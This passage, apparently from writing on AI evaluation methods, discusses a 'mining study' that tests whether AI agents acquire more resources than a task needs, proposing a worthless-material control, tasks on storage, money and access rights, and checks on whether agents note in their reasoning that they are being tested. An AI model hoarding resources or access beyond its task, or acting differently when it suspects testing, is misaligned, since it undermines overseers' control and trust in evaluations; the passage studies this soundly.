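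In the mining study, the researcher can partly address these concerns by adding a control in which the material is worthless. An agent that also takes twelve units of gravel when it needs ten is probably miscounting. Adding tasks about computer storage, money and access rights would cover more of what people mean by acquisitiveness. Realism is harder, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. The report should therefore describe how the test differs from deployment, and whether agents with higher budgets more often mention in their reasoning that they are being tested.
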